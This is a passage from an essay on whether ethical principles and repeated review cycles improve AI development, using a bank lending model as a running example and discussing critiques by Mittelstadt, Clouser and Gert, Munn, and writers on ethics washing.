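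They also noticed what helped people act on their concerns. Some had spare time, often because they worked at a research institute. Some had worked in more than one kind of organisation and so had learned to question the habits of each. Others had an official role that supported them. For example, a researcher at an international organisation could refuse to share victims' data with the police because protecting victims was their unit's job.

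The study is limited to fourteen people's accounts of their own decisions. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not watch them at work, assess how their systems affected anyone, or interview survivors or workers. Only the people who use the chatbot's quick-exit button could say whether it makes them safer, though it sounds like a good idea.

### Four barriers that a review may not remove

The same difficulties turn up across a wider literature. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), groups them into four barriers:

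- Perceived neutrality. Developers may think that technology is neutral and that only its users are responsible for harm, like the interviewee who left ethics to whoever applied the tool.
- Power to act. Software engineers can often spot ethical problems without a checklist. They may still keep quiet because they need the salary, fear for their future careers or would lose a work visa.
- Modularity. Teams assemble AI systems from parts that other people made, so nobody understands the whole and everyone can assume that any harm is somebody else's concern. AstraZeneca's missing training data are an example.
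- Organisational culture. A company that rewards speed will find it hard to take ethics seriously. Some developers at start-ups put off ethical questions because they were only building a prototype, although early versions shape the final product.

Ruster complains that technical remedies, such as software for measuring bias, don't address these barriers because they adjust models and procedures but leave a company's purposes, rules and incentives unchanged. The complaint has a long history. Ruster cites research on the largest American companies in 1994, most of which had adopted ethics codes or policies but varied widely in whether they did anything to put them into practice.

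A review cycle deals with some of the barriers better than others. Reviewers who look at a whole system can find problems they would miss by checking each part separately, and they can ask developers who claim to be neutral why they chose one measure of fairness over another. But they will hear little from an engineer whose right to live in the country depends on her job. Protecting her takes employment law or a confidential way to report concerns, rather than a better audit template. Ruster's review doesn't establish which barrier matters most, so a company with a limited budget would still have to find out what stops its own employees' concerns from being addressed.

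### What would count as proof

To show that review cycles help the people affected, researchers would need to compare organisations that use review cycles with similar ones that don't. Practice has changed across the industry since 2019, so a company that improved after adopting a review cycle might have improved without one.

A randomised trial could separate the two. Researchers could recruit a large number of banks and randomly assign some to carry on as before, some to review their lending models once before release, and some to repeat the review every year. Comparing the last two groups would matter most, because it would show whether repetition adds anything to one careful check. The banks in the first group could start their own reviews when the trial ended.

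The researchers would have to measure what happened to applicants, for example how many people who could have repaid a loan were refused one. Counting meetings or completed documents instead would reward symbolic compliance. Every bank would need to use the same method, such as making small loans to a random sample of the applicants its model would reject. The trial would also need to last several years, because defaults take time to appear.

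It would need to be large. The earlier figure of about 1,100 applicants in each group, for telling an approval rate of 75% from one of 80%, assumes that the applicants are independent of one another. But everyone who applies to the same bank faces the same model, so another applicant there adds less information than an applicant somewhere else. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by:

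1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of applicants measured at each bank, and r is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between banks. With 200 applicants per bank and r at 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. Each group would need about 5,500 applicants, from 28 banks. If r were 0.1, each group would need 115 banks. Measuring every bank before the trial as well as after it would reduce these numbers, because each bank could then be compared partly with itself.

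If each review took as much work as AstraZeneca's audit, reviewing 28 banks once each would take 56,000 person-hours. A review of one lending model should take far less, but the potential workload helps explain why researchers have mostly relied on interviews.

None of these authors reports a study of this kind. Mökander and Floridi did not measure effects on AI systems, Smith and colleagues relied on what employees said about themselves, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not assess the consequences of the systems they discussed. Deng and colleagues describe no trial that tracked a repeated review through to its effects on people. Such a trial could exist outside their collection, because they included only research that involved practitioners and would have excluded a study based entirely on loan records.

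Changes in the law may offer a cheaper test than a trial. The EU's duties for high-risk systems will apply to lending models from 2 December 2027, and researchers could compare refusals and defaults at lenders inside and outside the EU before and after that date. They would need to start collecting data well in advance, because companies often change their behaviour when they expect a new law, and some lenders may have been running their reviews for years by then.

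## Objections to guiding AI by principles

Even if a trial showed that repeated reviews protect applicants, some critics would still think the bank was wrong to start from principles. Some doubt that principles can guide AI development in particular, and others doubt that they can guide anyone.

### Four things medicine has

Mittelstadt argues that principles influence doctors because four things support them, and that AI development lacks all four. Principles will therefore probably achieve less in AI than they have in medicine.

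| Support | Medicine | AI development in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and fiduciary duties | Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a duty to put patients' interests first | Companies answer to their shareholders, and nobody has the standing of a patient |
| Professional history and norms | Doctors have revised their codes over centuries, often after failures | Developers come from many fields, and their codes are short and theoretical |
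| Proven methods of translation | Ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents | Methods that researchers have tried mostly in universities |
| Legal and professional accountability | Patients can sue, and boards can take away a doctor's licence | A professional association can expel members, but they can go on working |

The contrast between medicine and AI development may look exaggerated, since hospitals also have budgets and private companies develop most drugs. Mittelstadt replies that regulators limit how far hospitals and drug companies can put money before patients.

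A better reply is that the four supports may not matter equally. Doctors ran the Tuskegee study even though their profession had a common aim and a long history. After the study became public, the US government made review boards compulsory. If accountability matters most, AI's prospects are better than they appear in the table, because passing a law takes much less time than building up a professional history.

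### What has changed since 2019

Aims have probably changed least. The bank still wants profitable loans, and the nurse still wants to borrow. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers owe a legal duty of care to their customers and possibly to the general public. This is weaker than a fiduciary's duty to put the other person's interests first, because a company can take reasonable care while pursuing its own interests. Negligence may also be hard to prove, because an AI agent can cause harm in ways its developer could not easily have foreseen.

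AI is also moving into professions that do have strong duties, such as law, but those duties do not automatically extend to AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that many professional statutes place duties on a registered person, so they do not cover a system that drafts or advises.

A review cycle can't give the bank and its applicants the same goals. Mittelstadt says that without a common goal, ethical decisions become competitive instead of cooperative. A competitive process can still produce a fair result, but only if the weaker side has some power in it. Inviting refused applicants to speak to the committee lets them be heard but doesn't give them that power.

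Repeated review can do more about the lack of history. Mittelstadt notes that developers may never see the effects of their decisions, and cites research suggesting that people behave less ethically when they are far from their victims. Showing engineers the nurse's case during a review reduces that distance. After ten years, the bank would have a file of hard cases and the reasons for each decision, which new staff could consult.

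Doctors can learn from failures at hospitals where they have never worked, because other doctors write about them. One bank's file is not enough to provide a similar professional history. Banks would have to publish their cases, with names removed, and their lawyers might object to disclosing the banks' mistakes.

Many methods are now available. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) found 938 tools in an OECD catalogue in July 2025, including 24 trust or quality marks. Most of the tools address transparency, fairness and robustness, and far fewer address security or environmental effects. Training materials are the least common type. The trust marks mainly cover testing and monitoring of finished systems. They give less coverage to the design stage, when the bank should choose among its three meanings of a fair loan.

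Mittelstadt, however, complained that *proven* methods were lacking, and Papademas and colleagues counted tools without testing whether they work. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also says there is little evidence that ethics frameworks have changed how people design AI, but it cites Mittelstadt's 2019 paper for this claim, so it is not recent confirmation.

Accountability has probably changed most, at least formally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the EU's AI Act gives principles "statutory homes". Article 50, for example, turns part of the transparency principle into law by requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act's duties for lending models do not apply yet.

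Court cases could also help create a professional standard. Under *Bolam*, an English case about hospital treatment, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that AI developers could use the same defence by following an industry standard. The practice must also withstand logical scrutiny, so a bad practice would not protect a company just because all its competitors followed it. Review cycles can't impose sanctions themselves, but their records could help a court do so by showing what careful developers do.

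Mittelstadt wants to go further and license the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as face recognition for the police. A professional body could then punish developers by revoking their licences. But if the bank's managers released a model against an engineer's advice, revoking her licence would punish the wrong person. Mittelstadt recognises this problem and also wants AI ethics to cover organisations and their business models.

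### Headings without a theory

Mittelstadt accepts that principles have greatly influenced medicine. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked them there too. In a 1990 article, they argued that principles such as autonomy and justice are at best "checklists naming issues worth remembering", as Dale (2023), in *A Critique of Principlism*, quotes them. Their argument has three steps:

1. A guide to action has to help when moral considerations conflict.
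2. The four medical principles do not come from a single moral theory. Dale traces autonomy to Kant, beneficence to the utilitarians, justice to Rawls and non-maleficence to the Hippocratic tradition.
3. With no common theory behind them, nothing in the principles settles a conflict between them. Each is only a heading for a group of things to think about.

As a result, according to Dale, a doctor who has a feeling about what to do may find that autonomy and beneficence support different choices, and go with the feeling. The doctor then cites whichever theory supports the decision. The bank's head of lending could similarly cite privacy when a discrimination test would be awkward and fairness when the bank wants more data.

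*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds the same problem in AI audits, because the principle of fairness gives people no clear way to discuss which measure of fairness to use.

Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, replies that resolving conflicts between principles requires judgement in any field. Beauchamp and Childress draw their principles from the morality that reasonable people already share, and think people agree more about that morality than about any philosophical theory. When principles conflict, people can appeal to another principle, follow a procedure, defer to an authority, balance the principles or specify them further.

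Beauchamp's example is a doctor who treats patients and also uses them as research subjects. The medical profession could forbid doctors to do both with the same patient. If patients would lose too much under that rule, the profession could instead allow both roles as long as the doctor tells patients about the conflict of interest. The second rule creates a new duty. Beauchamp accepts that this is invention, and says that people decide much of what morality requires while developing their principles. Clouser and Gert could answer that this concedes their point, because the principles did not produce the rule. That seems right, but the objection is serious only if another approach would work better.

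A single theory might not do better at the bank. Take the two groups of 1,000 applicants from the earlier example, and suppose the bank could build either of two models. The first has equal errors. The second has equal approval and equal repayment:

| | Equal errors | Equal approval and repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved, and repay | 480 | 400 |
| Group A: approved, and default | 80 | 100 |
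| Group B: approved, and repay | 320 | 400 |
| Group B: approved, and default | 120 | 100 |
| Total who repay | 800 | 800 |
| Total who default | 200 | 200 |

A utilitarian who thinks every repaid loan does the same amount of good, and every default the same amount of harm, has no reason to prefer either model. If group B is poorer, a loan may do its members more good, which would favour the second model. But the committee would then have to estimate how much more good, and people will disagree about that too. The models tie exactly because the example uses round numbers, and in many other cases utilitarianism would clearly favour one model. That would still not help committee members who reject utilitarianism.

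The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* says that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum expects an ethical theory to, among other things, make practical recommendations and show how to test whether a principle is correct. Principlism can make practical recommendations once someone has specified the principles. To test the principles, Beauchamp relies on reflective equilibrium, which can leave people with principles that are coherent but wrong.

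Dale's own solution is to educate people in practical wisdom and rely on their character. Beauchamp also says that using principles well depends on character and moral insight, so their views are closer than they first appear. This gives the bank a reason to care about who sits on the committee as well as what procedure it follows.

A review cycle makes the excuses Dale describes easier to notice. If the head of lending puts privacy first in March and fairness first in June, the minutes will show it, and someone can ask what was different. The committee can also compare each new conflict with cases it has already settled. This method, called casuistry, resembles the way judges use precedents, and Beauchamp considers it compatible with principles. Casuistry makes decisions more consistent, but the committee could still repeat an earlier mistake.

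### Meaningless, isolated and toothless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes three charges against AI principles.

One objection is that AI principles are meaningless because their key words are contested. Under one set of principles, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. But computing uses energy, and the resulting emissions harm some of those creatures while people enjoy the benefits. The oil and gas industry promotes its own use of AI as "sustainable". Munn concludes that a company can define such words to suit products it has already planned.

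Defenders of guidelines reply that Munn has picked weak examples. Some guidelines break a handful of principles down into dozens of requirements. They may also tell developers to choose between conflicting aims and explain their choice. One set advises that accuracy may matter more than explainability in healthcare but less in policing. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes an ethical framework for AI that behaves like a person, likewise treats vagueness as a reason to make principles more specific, not to abandon them.

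This reply is good but limited. The loan example supports keeping the general word, since no single measure of fairness would suit every use. But a rule that tells developers to choose a measure and explain their choice is easy to satisfy. Even if a reviewer confirms that the bank chose equal errors and published its reasons, the choice may still be poor.

Munn calls principles "isolated" because the industry and education system around them largely ignore ethics. He cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed that ethics mattered but said their development practices did not take it into account. In an experiment, software developers and students who were told to consider their profession's code of ethics made decisions no different from those of a control group.

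Defenders say that principles can change a culture because they give people a common vocabulary and standards to hold one another to. Medicine, for example, moved from "doctor knows best" to respect for patients' choices. Doctors who believe in that principle make sure patients understand an operation, in ways no written rule could fully cover, while doctors who don't may only make sure patients sign the form.

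The experiment suggests that reading a code is not enough to produce this kind of change. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that helps explain why. It found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced it and made it part of their culture. Munn's evidence therefore counts against publishing principles and doing nothing more. It is much less relevant to a bank that tests its models against a requirement every quarter, although a review won't change the culture much if the bank still promotes people only for launching products.

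"Toothless" means that nothing happens to a company that breaks its principles. O'Hara (2026) makes the underlying point in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*: "There is no legal demand to be ethical". Defenders answer that enforcement is a separate job that laws and standards can do. They compare guidelines to the CE mark, which many manufacturers put on their own products to declare that they meet European rules. But the mark works partly because authorities can take a product off the market, so the comparison also supports Munn's argument.

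Munn adds that principles do harm by using up money and expertise that could go to better things. He suggests working with the groups AI harms most, and doing more practical work on accuracy, documentation and auditing. But SMACTR, one of his examples of good auditing, checks a system against the company's own principles, so a company that gave up principles would need something else to audit against.

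His point about cost is still fair. The hours that the bank's committee spends on reviews could go to hearing appeals from refused applicants, and nobody has shown which would help them more. An organization can't assume that a review cycle is the best use of its money.

### Principles as a constitution

Morley and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness by comparing principles to a country's constitution, which leaves the details to legislation. On this view, "be fair" is the foundation for the bank's requirement about wrongful refusals and should not be expected to replace it.

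A vague phrase in a constitution can have real effects. The US Constitution promises everyone "the equal protection of the laws", which is about as open to argument as "be fair". In 1896, the Supreme Court decided that racial segregation was compatible with those words, but in 1954 it decided that segregated public schools were not. New cases and arguments had led the judges to read the same text differently, and states had to obey the new ruling.

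AI principles usually lack the institutions and procedures that come with a constitution. A legislature can pass laws under the constitution, courts can strike those laws down, and the constitution is usually harder to change than an ordinary law. At the bank, the same managers could write the principle, derive the requirement from it, judge whether the model meets the requirement, and later change the principle, the requirement or the judgment. A refused applicant can't take the bank to court for breaking the principle "be fair" unless a law protects her.

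So the analogy answers the complaint that principles are meaningless, but not the complaint that they are toothless. A review cycle comes closer to a constitutional system if different people do the different jobs. The bank would need reviewers who act as a court and can throw out a requirement that does not fit the principle, even when the model meets that requirement.

### Ethics washing

Munn's last charge leads to the more serious accusation of ethics washing, in which ethics becomes what Wilfley and colleagues call "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". A company may use ethical language to hold off regulation without changing what it does.

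Ordinary business incentives give a company that has no intention of changing as much reason to publish principles as one that intends to change. Publishing them costs almost nothing and improves the company's reputation, since outsiders can't easily tell who means it. Lawmakers may also decide that an industry with so many principles can regulate itself.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies have used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation. But she also objects to "ethics bashing", in which critics treat ethics as nothing more than the boards and voluntary schemes that companies set up in its name, and then dismiss it altogether.

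On this view, both sides make the same mistake of treating ethics as a tool. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a form of inquiry that people can use to question any arrangement, including self-regulation. Critics of ethics washing need it too. For example, someone who says that a bank's fairness committee is a sham and that applicants deserve better is making a moral claim.

Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values and behaviour of AI systems. For example, a bank's lending model learns from records that depend on whom people chose to lend to, and exposing the bank's publicity as misleading would not correct those records.

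Bietti's argument defends ethics as a subject, but it doesn't tell an outsider whether to trust a particular bank. A review cycle might help with that, or it might only make the publicity more convincing. Suppose half of all companies are sincere and half are washing. The percentages in the middle columns are invented:

| What an outsider sees | Sincere companies that do this | Washing companies that do this | Chance that a company doing this is sincere |
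|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes principles | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| It reports a review every year | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| It publishes a review that delayed one of its own products | 40% | 5% | 89% |

If there are equal numbers of sincere and washing companies, the last column is s ÷ (s + w), where s and w are the shares of sincere and washing companies that use a given practice. For yearly reviews, this is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

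On these figures, a yearly review is only weak evidence of sincerity, and it could become weaker. If the public starts to trust companies that hold reviews, more ethics-washing companies will hold them. Once 90% of ethics-washing companies do, an outsider can't infer anything about a company's sincerity from its yearly review. A published delay is better evidence because it costs the company money, although many sincere companies will have no delays to publish because their products passed review.

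A company can also conduct genuine reviews but measure the wrong things. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a more efficient way to test language models for unfairness, warns that companies might audit only the measures on which they do well. The bank could report equal error rates every year and never mention approval rates. Letting outsiders choose some of the measures would make such selective reporting harder.

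Repeated reviews do make ethics washing harder to keep up. If the bank writes this year that it will fix its treatment of career breaks, next year's reviewers can check whether it did. More employees will have seen the records, and any of them might contradict the official account. These advantages depend on someone reading the reports closely. A lawmaker who learns only that the bank has held ten annual reviews may be more impressed than by a page of principles, without having better reason to be.

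A company engaged in ethics washing gains most from the review cycle by using it to argue against regulation. That argument fails even if the reviews are sincere. If a bank reviews its AI voluntarily, for example, an applicant it refuses has no right to a remedy, and the bank can end the reviews whenever it likes.

### Can a rule be too clear?

Most of these critics complain that principles are too vague. In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap* (2024), Christian Herzog and Sabrina Blank object to the usual solution of clear, actionable rules or guidance from outside ethics experts when people demand it mainly so that customers will trust AI or adopt it faster. They argue that meeting those demands tends to turn ethics into another kind of technical implementation.

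The reasoning is roughly that working out what a principle means in a particular setting takes ethical reflection, but a sufficiently clear rule lets people comply without reflecting. If an organisation closes the gap between principles and practice by handing out such rules, its engineers have one more specification to meet and may understand the ethical problem no better.

For example, an engineer could run the bank's test for career breaks for years without knowing why it exists. If the next model marked people down for moving house after a divorce, it would pass that test, and the engineer would have no reason to connect the two problems.

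Hankins, who reviewed the article for the Bassetti Foundation, reports that Herzog and Blank regard these demands as an expression of "ethics as a service". That description fits a technology company that sells ethics audits better than it fits the proposal by Morley and colleagues, which leaves staff to decide what each principle means for their system. Morley and colleagues share the worry. They reject having outsiders do everything, partly because staff might stop thinking about ethics. But the demand that Herzog and Blank criticise does exist, since founders at Digital Catapult asked for a checklist.

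In one paper, Mittelstadt objects that commitments to fairness and dignity are not specific enough to guide anyone, and also warns against oversimplifying ethical debates to make them computable. These objections are consistent because vagueness and precision cause problems at different points. An engineer who has to finish a model this week needs a test with a clear standard for passing, but the people who wrote the test need to keep checking whether passing still means what they intended.

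Software agents make both problems worse. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and drew lessons for software teams. An agent that adds a feature to a program also decides how long to keep users' data, whether to record personal details in a log and whether blind people can use the new screen. Because these look like technical details, a developer may approve them all without noticing that they were choices. Cheong and colleagues conclude that ethics can't be a separate module, which supports Herzog and Blank.

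Their practical advice, though, includes some definite rules. They want teams to decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, back up written instructions with automatic checks, and keep each batch of an agent's changes small enough for someone to review properly. These rules support reflection rather than replace it, because they make sure a person sees the choice while there is still time to think about it.

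The hardest of Herzog and Blank's demands to meet is that developers do the reflecting themselves, treating ethical problems as part of their profession and working through them with people who know the subject from experience. A committee that meets quarterly without the engineers would not achieve this, however good its decisions were. The bank could at least send the engineers the nurse's story and the committee's reasons along with the test, so that they might recognise the next case the test does not cover.
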